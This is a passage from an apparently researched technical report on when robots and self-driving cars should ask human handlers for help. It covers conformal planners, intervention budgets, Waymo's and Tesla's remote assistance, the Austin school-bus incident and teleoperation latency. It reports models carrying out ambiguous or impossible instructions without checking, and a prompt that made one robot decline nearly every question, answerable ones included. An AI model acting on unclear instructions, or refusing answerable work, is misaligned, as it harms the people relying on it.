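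KnowNo reduces the number of questions, but a robot that needs help in nine trials out of ten can hardly work alone. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary work should produce fewer requests. The number of requests also depends on the language model, because a weaker model needs more help from the handler to meet the guaranteed success rate. When the team switched to GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks with a request rose from 67% to 86%.

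The guarantee also depends on several assumptions that are least likely to hold outside the known domain. New tasks must come from the same range as the calibration examples. The text given to the language model must describe the objects correctly. If the vision system lists a torn bag as "bag", the robot would not ask about the tear. The handler must always answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it has chosen. In the office kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, which was below the 85% target.

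KnowNo also leaves L and c out of the decision. The engineers choose one acceptable error rate for all mistakes, whether the robot puts an apple in the wrong bin or metal in a microwave. The calculation does not include the handler's time.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. A demand for fewer errors lowers the threshold, so more options survive and the robot asks more often. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, attribute much of this to the way developers train language models, which takes no account of the sets that KnowNo later builds from their scores. They recalculate the threshold δ repeatedly during training and add a penalty proportional to

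max(r − δ, 0)

where r is the probability of the strongest wrong action. The penalty applies in full only when the right action is comfortably above the threshold, so the model first learns to find the right action and then learns to push its rivals out of the set. In a simulated grid world with written instructions, Wang and colleagues report fewer help requests than with ordinary training or an earlier method of this kind. The planner still assumes that the handler's answer is right.

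### Novelty, risk and a budget of interruptions

KnowNo chooses among steps that a language model can put into words. Many failures happen within a step, such as when a gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses these failures by handing control to a person in two situations.

One is novelty, which the software measures by the disagreement among several copies of the policy. The other is risk, which the method defines as

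risk = 1 − Q

Q is a trained network's estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current position, discounted more the longer success takes. A robot may need both a risk estimate based on Q and a check for novelty to decide when to ask for help. When a robot threads a ring over a peg, for example, the ring's position at the peg can be familiar, because every attempt passes through it, and still be where most attempts fail. In an unfamiliar position, the risk estimate is unreliable because the network has never seen anything similar, so novelty alone triggers the request.

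The handler sets a budget, which is the share of time steps that may trigger a request, and the software sets each threshold so that the same share of the robot's past states lies above it. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 past states, the 100 most novel states and the 100 riskiest lie above their thresholds. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, close to the 1% that the team had set for each.

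The robot regains control only when its proposed movement is close to the handler's and its risk is below the median of past states. This test is stricter than the one for keeping control. It prevents the robot from handing over again a moment later, but it makes interventions longer.

With a person available to help, the simulated robot completed the ring task in all 20 attempts. A version without the risk trigger succeeded in 18 attempts, and a version without the novelty trigger succeeded in 12, though each version had also learned from different corrections. On a surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the full method succeeded in all 15 attempts, with an average of 0.4 interventions per attempt.

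Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to look after three simulated robots at once. When the robots used ThriftyDAgger to ask for help, the participants played a card-matching game between requests, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. When the participants had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1, even though there was no card game. With an older method that asked for help 22 times per session, compared with eight for ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 3.0. The study was small, but it suggests that well-timed requests can work better than constant watching.

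A budget is a practical substitute for c because a handler can more easily say how often she is willing to be interrupted than estimate c. But the thresholds come from states the robot has already visited, so in a new warehouse they could produce many times the agreed number of requests. Neither trigger depends on p₂, so the robot will also use part of its budget on the hopelessly split bag.

### A robot that learns when help works

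In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, present a method that does consider p₂. Their robot explores tunnel-like places and sometimes gets stuck or circles over ground it has already covered. A remote operator can help by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers argue that earlier methods decided when to ask based on the robot's own competence, uncertainty or risk, and did not account for how much the quality of human help varies.

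Their software chooses at each moment between carrying on and sending an alert. A neural network estimates the long-run value of each choice from the robot's recent speed, movement and newly explored area, the time since the last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. During training, the same network also had to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. These predictions correspond roughly to p₁ and p₂, but they measure progress instead of failure.

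The team trained the network on records of 134 simulated navigation episodes, without letting it experiment on a robot. The episodes covered four scenarios with narrow passages, junctions, dead ends and uneven ground, and the team cut them into more than 99,000 overlapping training sequences. At each step the network earned one point if the robot explored new ground and lost one if it did not. An alert that led to a useful intervention earned

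1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the additional area explored. That comes to 8.3 points for one square metre and approaches 11 for large gains. An alert followed by a useless intervention lost a point. If nobody responded, the alert lost a point when the robot freed itself and earned one when it stayed stuck. A successful alert therefore carries no charge for the operator's time, so c enters the training only through the penalties for alerts that were useless or unnecessary.

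Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three alternatives:

- Fixed thresholds sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.
- A score-based rule used the network's two predictions directly and sent an alert when expected progress alone was below 0.2 and expected progress with help was above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.
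- A contextual bandit, LinUCB, learned from the same data but chose the action with the best estimated immediate reward, plus a bonus for uncertainty, and did not plan ahead.

The team ran 100 simulated trials on maps not used in training. Software imitated the operators, using records of 27 real people, and placed more helpful points when imitating an expert than when imitating a novice. Each cell gives the average with expert help, then with novice help.

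| Alert policy | Area explored (m²) | Time to recover (s) | Area gained in the 10 s after an alert (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199 / 190 | 71 / 101 | 7.1 / 5.3 |
| Score-based rule | 219 / 205 | 44 / 64 | 9.4 / 6.9 |
| Contextual bandit | 224 / 206 | 39 / 57 | 9.9 / 8.0 |
| Learned policy | 232 / 217 | 29 / 41 | 15.0 / 12.0 |

The learned policy did best on every measure, though it explored only 3% to 5% more area than the bandit. The two extra predictions seem to account for that lead. When the researchers removed them from training, the policy explored 220 square metres with expert help and 199 with novice help, slightly less than the bandit.

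A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have freed itself anyway, so the team replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). The rule requires this comparison, but few studies of help requests include it.

Twenty people then supervised a physical Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor site. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its photographs. The score-based rule and the bandit were not part of this test.

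The robot explored 569 square metres on average without alerts, 596 with fixed thresholds and 678 with the learned policy. The learned policy sent 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for fixed thresholds, and 63% of its alerts led to an intervention and measurable progress, compared with 47%. On a standard questionnaire where lower is better, participants rated their workload on average at 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with fixed thresholds and 39.5 with the learned policy. Recovery took 11 seconds instead of 14, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of the alerts did not differ significantly.

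Jiang and colleagues also report that the area explored per alert rose from 50 to 73 square metres. The success rate of alerts is better evidence, because area per alert divides everything the robot explored by the number of alerts, so it rises whenever a robot asks less. By the success-rate measure, more than a third of the learned policy's alerts still achieved nothing measurable.

The policy's use of alerts fits the rule well. It sent most of them when it predicted little progress alone, and in those situations it sent more when it predicted that help would work. However, most participants were novices, and the study covered one kind of task at one site. The simulated operators also answered immediately, so the simulation does not show whether the policy would still choose well if every answer took a minute.

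### Models that guess instead of asking

People often make requests that no robot could carry out or answer as stated. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot there. Of these questions, 32.4% could not be answered from what the robot could have seen. For example, someone might ask whether the bathroom floor is wet before the robot has been in the bathroom, and a robot that answers "dry" could cause a fall.

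The team then built a test from 1,636 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 43% of the unanswerable questions, GPT-5 declined 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1%. People declined 91%. The models did worst when a question could refer to several objects, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with several white cabinets. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the problem in 4% of these cases, compared with 89% for people.

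Models show the same weakness when they are told to act. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with photographs from robot datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out without checking first. Some instructions mentioned a missing object, some were physically impossible, and others contradicted themselves or left the target unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, on 39% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google developed for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%.

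Again the models almost never held back when an instruction was ambiguous. On average, the six models did so on only 2.6% of instructions that fitted several objects, compared with 41% of those that mentioned a missing object. GPT-5.4 picked a target in all 420 ambiguous cases, according to Yeke and colleagues' detailed results. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 14% of instructions with reasoning turned off and on 10% at the highest setting. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning leads a model to find workarounds. These models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

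A simple change to the prompt seems to help models hold back from bad instructions. When Yeke and colleagues told the models that holding back was acceptable and gave an example of each kind of bad instruction, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18% to 94%. But every instruction in the test was bad, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often the new prompt would make a robot refuse a good request.

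Wu and colleagues included answerable questions, and their results suggest that this problem is serious. A prompt that encouraged one model, Qwen2.5-VL, to decline questions it couldn't answer raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 29% to 76%, but its overall accuracy at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions stayed at about 60%. For a robot that explored a building before answering, a more detailed prompt raised the share to 99%, but the robot then declined nearly everything, including most of the questions it could have answered. In terms of the rule, the prompt made the robot ask more often without improving its estimate of p₁.

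Further training on labelled examples gave better results, but Qwen2.5-VL hardly used the images. It had learned that questions with certain words, such as "who", tended to be unanswerable. It declined 83% of unanswerable questions, and 89% of its refusals were correct, but it still declined 83% when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. A small text-only program did about as well. A robot that decides this way will ask about the wrong things when people phrase their requests differently.

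Unlike models that answer in words, a vision-language-action model outputs only movements, so it has no direct way to object. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight such models simulated tasks with a false or impossible premise, such as an instruction to move an object that was not there. The models completed the original task less often than when the instruction made sense, but they often kept reaching for the original object and failed later rather than holding back. In tasks that a model could do normally but failed under the false premise, its first 20 movements were still similar to those of a normal run. Adding an instruction to check the premise first did not reliably help. A handler who sees only that the task failed cannot tell whether the robot held back or tried and missed.

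Even a model that can ask may do so for poor reasons. Pathak and Krishna gave six open models images of failed robot attempts and let them name the cause or choose "cannot be determined". Qwen2.5-VL chose that answer for every dropped object when the option was listed last, but for at most 6% of them when it was listed first. They also told the models the penalty for asking a question and raised it from the equivalent of one retry to ten. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time at every penalty level, and Llama 3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low and its own diagnoses were poor. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties and ignore the model's own confidence. Their results support this, at least for open models of this size.

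A robot can sometimes find the answer without asking a person. In the same simulation, the camera images showed almost nothing about why an object had been dropped, and the best image classifier identified the cause 55% of the time. A classifier using the force sensors in the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. When the team gave the models the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. Reading a sensor also takes far less effort than interrupting a person, who may see no more than the camera does.

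When the models did ask, a single answer raised the accuracy of four of them to between 70% and 81%, making them about as reliable as the simulated person who answered. Those answers used the exact wording of the robot's list of causes. When the team rephrased them in everyday language, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. A model told that an object "skidded out" of the gripper could conclude that the object had never been there. The value of p₂ therefore depends on how the robot interprets the answer as well as on what the handler knows.

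## What happens when a robot asks a remote handler

A driverless car that needs help sends a request to a handler in an office, who may be on another continent. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about these handlers to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's handlers advise its driverless trucks much as a dispatcher advises a human driver, for instance about an unusual road closure. The other companies described similar work under various job titles, but the handlers' powers differ between companies.

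### One request from start to finish

Waymo's letter to Markey cites an example video in which a handler suggests a route to a car. The car has detected a cyclist about to enter that path, so it waits. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the handler suggests rejoining the road, and the car drives on.

A robot asks a remote handler for help when its software meets an ambiguous situation. Waymo says that its cars may also ask when they could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares asking for help to phoning a friend. The system then assigns the request to an available handler who has passed a certification test for that kind of task. Nobody at Waymo continuously watches the car, so the handler has to understand the scene from whatever the car transmits.

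Companies differ in what they show their handlers. Zoox's handlers see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, along with the software's next planned action. Motional's handlers get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors, but no picture or sound from the cabin. Waymo's handlers sometimes have to say whether a car is empty or clean, which presumably requires a view of the interior.

The questions also differ between companies. Waymo's questions range from those simple checks to how to get around an obstacle. A Motional car first stops safely, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The handler can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's handlers approve or suggest choices that may take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

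After the handler answers, the car's software checks the advice against what its sensors show. If a Motional car detects an object in the planned path, it does not proceed, whatever the handler suggested. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

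At Waymo, the exchange takes seconds on average, and the software stays in control throughout. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a handler answers. If an Aurora truck gets no answer, it makes a fallback stop, for example by pulling off the freeway. If nobody can help a Motional car remotely, it stays where it is, and the company may send someone to it.

An answer that takes seconds comes too late to prevent most collisions, and Waymo says it did not design remote assistance to prevent them. In January 2026, a Waymo car braked but still hit a child crossing a street in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that a Waymo handler in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the curb. The child reported minor injuries.

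Waymo logs every exchange and judges its handlers by correctness and handling time. These measures can conflict, because studying a scene more carefully delays the answer. A handler who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs remedial training before taking live requests again.

### Advice, nudges and remote driving

Six of the seven companies say that their handlers cannot drive the vehicle. The table summarises what each company told Markey.

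| Company | What a handler may do | Where handlers work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposals or suggest others | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, tell the car to move or stop | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States |
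| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path; a special team can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California |

Waymo reserves its 2 mph prompt for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained handler in the United States can tell the car to move forward a short distance at fixed steering angles to get it out of the traffic lane. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the prompt outside training. The company does not count it as remote driving, although the handler would choose a specific movement for the car.

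Tesla's handlers have much more power. They can change the destination, lock or unlock the doors and restart the car's systems. If nothing else works, they can drive the car themselves. Tesla says in one part of its letter that they may take control only at 2 mph or less, and in another that they may do so only when the car is stationary. They can then drive at up to 10 mph, which is about 4.5 metres a second, compared with 0.9 at 2 mph.

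Tesla argues that this power lets a handler quickly move a car out of a bad position, without waiting for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it. This is a real advantage when a car is stuck across a junction or a railway line. But the car also carries out the handler's mistakes. The safeguards that Tesla lists include limits on speed and acceleration and checks of the connection and the car's systems, none of which would reveal that the handler has misjudged the distance to a wall. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports with the federal government, one of which, involving a Model Y, was officially classed as a remote-operator collision. One report is not enough to establish how risky remote driving is, since Tesla has not said how often its handlers drive.

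### Who is on duty at Waymo

Waymo had about 70 handlers on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They supported 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo wrote in its letter that about half of its handlers work in two cities in the Philippines. The team that deals with collisions, police and other complex events works only in the United States.

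These staffing figures are probably out of date. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo served six US cities in February and 15 by August. Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo told Markey that it adjusts staffing to the number of requests, and that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, so the number of handlers may not have grown as fast as the fleet.

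The use of handlers abroad has drawn more political attention than anything else in the letters. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to employ them, and the only one where a substantial share of handlers have no US driving licence. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Republican Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because the rules of the road differ. It also objects to the longer transmission delay and to the possibility that foreign rather than US law would govern data security.

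Waymo replies that its handlers in the Philippines must hold a valid Philippine licence, have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak good English, and that it trains them in local road rules. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visited one of the centres and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. Such an audit can establish that a company follows its procedures, but not how often its handlers are wrong. Neither Waymo nor Markey has published error rates for handlers in the two countries, so it is unknown whether those in the Philippines make more mistakes.

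Working conditions also differ between companies. May Mobility's handlers work shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's handlers work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week.

### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked how often handlers step in, and all seven companies declined to say. His office considers this the most important finding. It argues that the companies are overstating their cars' autonomy if the cars often need human guidance, and that lawmakers cannot judge the risks without knowing how often they do. It finds Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's handlers can drive the cars remotely.

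Waymo argues that the number of requests is not relevant to judging how well its software performs, because its cars often send requests when they could manage alone and usually resolve the question themselves. It also says that competitors could use the number to track its engineering progress. May Mobility warned that companies count these events differently, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro said that publishing operational details could weaken security and privacy.

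In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, that share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional credits to improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. Motional has not disclosed the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show whether its cars need help more or less often than before.

Waymo is right that a count of requests is a poor measure of safety, because a car may ask often out of caution or fail without asking at all. But that is a reason to publish better numbers rather than none. The useful ones would be how often an answer changed what the car did, how often the answer was wrong, and how often the car followed a wrong answer.

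Markey asked what share of sessions altered the car's plan, and for a description of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Aurora repeated that its handlers do not drive. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, which would not cover a wrong answer that caused no crash. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February 2026, five weeks after one of its handlers gave a car a wrong answer in Austin, Texas. The NTSB published an account of that case two weeks after the letter.

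### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The westbound bus was in the right lane, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the road was dry. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation and to stay stopped.

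An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a help request with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car drove past in the lane to its right. A handler in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

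Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Nobody crashed. The NTSB calls its account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause.

The incident was one of many. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by late 2025, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo announced a recall in December and said it had already installed the corrected software on every affected car by mid-November. The Austin car therefore passed the bus about two months after the repair. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of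 the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards.

The school district asked Waymo to suspend its cars while students were being picked up and dropped off, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, reports that the company considers its cars better than human drivers around school buses. He estimates, on a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the cars break school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. He adds that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, so other cities may have missed similar incidents.

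The NTSB later added another violation, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the Austin case as ongoing on 20 April. Koopman expects the final report to take one to two years. Until the agency publishes more, it is unclear how many of the other violations involved a handler and how many were silent failures.

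### How a wrong "No" got through

The handler made this case worse. The car had stopped correctly and broke the law only after asking for help. In the rule for when to ask, the chance of failure with help (p₂) can therefore exceed the chance of failure without it (p₁). Waymo's cars ask even when they could proceed confidently, which makes this more likely because many requests will come from cars that were about to do the right thing. The formula in the first section counts the errors that handlers catch but not the errors they cause.

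The question was part of the problem because it combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the handler saw some other kind of bus, or a school bus with its lights off. A wrong "Yes" would only have made an empty car wait a little longer for the bus to leave, but the wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children.

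The handler may also have had little evidence. The NTSB has not reported what the handler saw, for how long, or whether the stop arms were visible in the picture. The handler had not been watching the street, and four other cars had passed the bus before the handler answered. Those passing cars could have made the scene look normal, though this is only a guess.

The car then acted on the answer. How much a "No" should have counted depends on how likely the software thought it was that the signals were active, and on how often handlers are wrong. Suppose the software had put that likelihood at 90%, and handlers answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, whichever answer is true. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

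(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

With these invented numbers, a car that went ahead after every "No" would illegally pass a bus about one time in three. If the picture were poor and handlers were wrong 20% of the time, the figure would be 69%. If the software had started at 50%, a "No" from the more accurate handlers would still leave a 5% chance of passing illegally. The NTSB has not reported how confident the software was, but the car had stopped, which suggests that it had some evidence of its own, and one answer was enough to override it.

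The software's ability to refuse advice, the companies' main safeguard, does not seem well suited to this kind of mistake. Waymo's example of a refusal involves a cyclist about to enter the path, and Motional's involves an object in the way. In both cases the sensors detect something that makes the movement unsafe at that moment. In Austin the bus was on the other side of the road, and the car's lane may well have been clear. Driving on was dangerous because a child might step out, and illegal because of the signals the car had asked about, so a software check for obstacles would not have detected the mistake.

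Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances about dangerous advice, and the NTSB's account supports that doubt. The office also asks whether the handler had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB has reported no findings on either question, and neither possibility looks like a strong explanation. The handlers whom Waymo allows to work with a Philippine licence are in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter little when the bus was standing still, unless its signals had only just come on.

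### A remote operator in the home

NEO is a humanoid robot for housework, made by 1X. For difficult chores, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset can control it remotely in what 1X calls Expert Mode, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This resembles Tesla's remote driving more than Waymo's advice, because the operator controls the robot's movements directly.

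The owner, not the robot, arranges the help. Owners use an app to set the times when an operator may take over, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* stresses that this happens only on request. The owner therefore has to judge in advance which chores lie outside NEO's known domain, which is difficult with a new product. 1X planned to deliver the robot by December 2026 but had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* (2026). Scheduled help also doesn't cover accidents that happen outside the booked time.

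Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, says that NEO cannot pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, which should reduce the harm from mistakes by the software or the operator. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can declare rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms off limits during remote control, and 1X promises to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear on video.

1X also uses data the robot records during real household tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety, according to the company's answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. 1X says that it does not sell this data or use it to build profiles of its customers, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot. Børnich has also said that the company cannot improve the product without customers' data, so it has a strong interest in their not opting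 out.

Defenders of home robots point out that people already let cleaners and electricians into their houses. Critics answer that a robot stays there permanently, and that anyone who hacked it would control its camera and arms. Motional can deny its handlers any view of the cabin because they only need to see the road. A home robot's operator has to see the kitchen to unload a dishwasher, and so also sees anyone who walks in, even if software blurs their faces.

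## How quickly a person can take over

A home robot that is waiting beside a dishwasher can wait another minute for its operator. A moving robot gives a handler only the time that remains before it does harm, and several steps use up that time before the handler's command has any effect. An intervention works only if

t(detect) + t(up) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(down) + t(robot) < T

The first term is the time until an alarm sounds or the handler notices a problem. The picture then takes t(up) to reach the handler, who needs t(understand) to make sense of it and t(decide) to choose a response. The command takes t(down) to reach the robot, which needs t(robot) to carry it out. T is the time between the start of the error and the harm. Researchers who study drivers call the part of T after the alarm the "time budget".

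### A car at 30 mph and an arm beside a worker

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and its alarm sounds as soon as an obstacle appears. The signal delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, and the handler takes 2 seconds to understand the scene and decide. The command arrives after 2.5 seconds, by which time the vehicle has travelled 13.4 × 2.5 = 33.5 metres. If it then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 13 metres to stop. The handler can therefore prevent a collision only if the obstacle is more than about 46 metres away when the alarm sounds.

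The vehicle travels 6.7 of the first 33.5 metres because of network delay and the other 26.8 while waiting for the handler. Even with a perfect connection, the command would come too late for a child who steps out 20 metres ahead. A slow detector adds much more distance. The vision-language model in Sentinel took 14 seconds per answer, during which this vehicle would cover 188 metres.

If a robot arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a worker half a metre away, T is half a second. With the same delays, the arm could travel 2.5 metres before the command arrived. The signal's round trip alone takes up all of T. A handler beside the arm with a thumb on the stop button avoids the network delay but may still need 0.7 seconds to react. Slowing the arm helps far more than speeding up the connection, because at 10 centimetres per second the arm takes five seconds to cross the same gap.

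### The delays that companies reported

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven robotaxi and truck companies about latency, the delay between vehicle and handler. The table gives their one-way figures from 2026.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not stated |
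| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the handler, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not stated | Not stated |

These published figures cover only the signal's travel time. Markey had asked how long a person takes to start dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's input. Waymo gave the total separately, as "a matter of seconds", so a handler's reading and thinking probably take at least several times as long as the transmission.

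The dispute over Waymo's centres abroad seems to concern a minor part of the delay. Markey's office stresses that their latency is two-thirds higher than that of the US centres, but at 30 mph a vehicle travels only 1.3 metres in the extra 100 ms that each one-way transmission takes. Waymo compares its connection to the blink of an eye. That is fair for the median, but half of all transmissions take longer, and Waymo has not said how much longer. May Mobility's worst-case delay is about four times its typical one. If the worst case occurred in both directions, a vehicle at 30 mph would travel 13.4 metres during transmission alone.

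The most important missing entry in the table is Tesla's, because its handlers can drive the car, and delay matters much more when driving than when giving advice.

### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

Markey's office writes that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and cites a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), participants did several driving tasks, including a course of pylons, a double curve and parking, with delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. A delay of 150 ms did not significantly impair their driving. At 300 ms they drove clearly worse, especially among the pylons, but could often cope with simple or slow tasks.

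The evidence that a 300 ms delay makes difficult remote driving worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that 300 ms is a general danger threshold. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) even used 300 ms as the tolerable limit, allowing 50 ms for sensors and actuators and 250 ms for the network.

If that limit applies to the whole loop, as seems likely, the one-way figures in the table make the connections look better than they are. A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, turns the wheel, and sees the result only after the command has reached the car and a new picture has come back. Drivers who don't see a correction take effect tend to add more, and then have to undo it. A connection with a 150 ms delay each way uses up 300 ms before the camera or the steering adds any delay.

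Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people remotely drive a simulated car past hazards such as a rolling box, pedestrians getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. Participants drove with 100 or 300 ms of added delay and either poor or better video. Each also did one drive with no added delay and the best video. With 300 ms of added delay instead of 100, they reversed the steering more often, a sign of over-correction. Their crash rate was also 2.3 times as high, but there were so few crashes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6, so it's unclear whether the extra delay caused more crashes.

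The simulator itself also added a delay of about 413 ms between a turn of the wheel and the change on the screen. Nobody in the experiment drove with less than that, so it cannot test whether trouble starts at 300 ms. Participants were able to drive at total delays of 500 to 700 ms, at average speeds of roughly 14 mph. With 100 ms of added delay and poor video, they crashed about once in every four drives. The route was full of staged hazards, but that is still a high crash rate for a method meant to rescue cars from difficult places.

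Video quality mattered too. With 300 ms of added delay, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best-case drives when the video was better, but the team could not establish this when the video was poor. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put much weight on the heart measurements, but these are hard to use. Their results table shows heart rate rising with delay while the interval between heartbeats gets longer, which cannot both be true.

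Delay matters less when a handler is advising a stopped vehicle, because nobody is steering through the connection. The handler gives one answer about a scene that is usually changing slowly, so half a second seldom makes a difference. The answer can still go out of date if a cyclist arrives or a school bus switches on its signals, which is one reason for the software to check it before acting. May Mobility also blocks expired commands, according to its letter to Markey. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

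### How long drivers take

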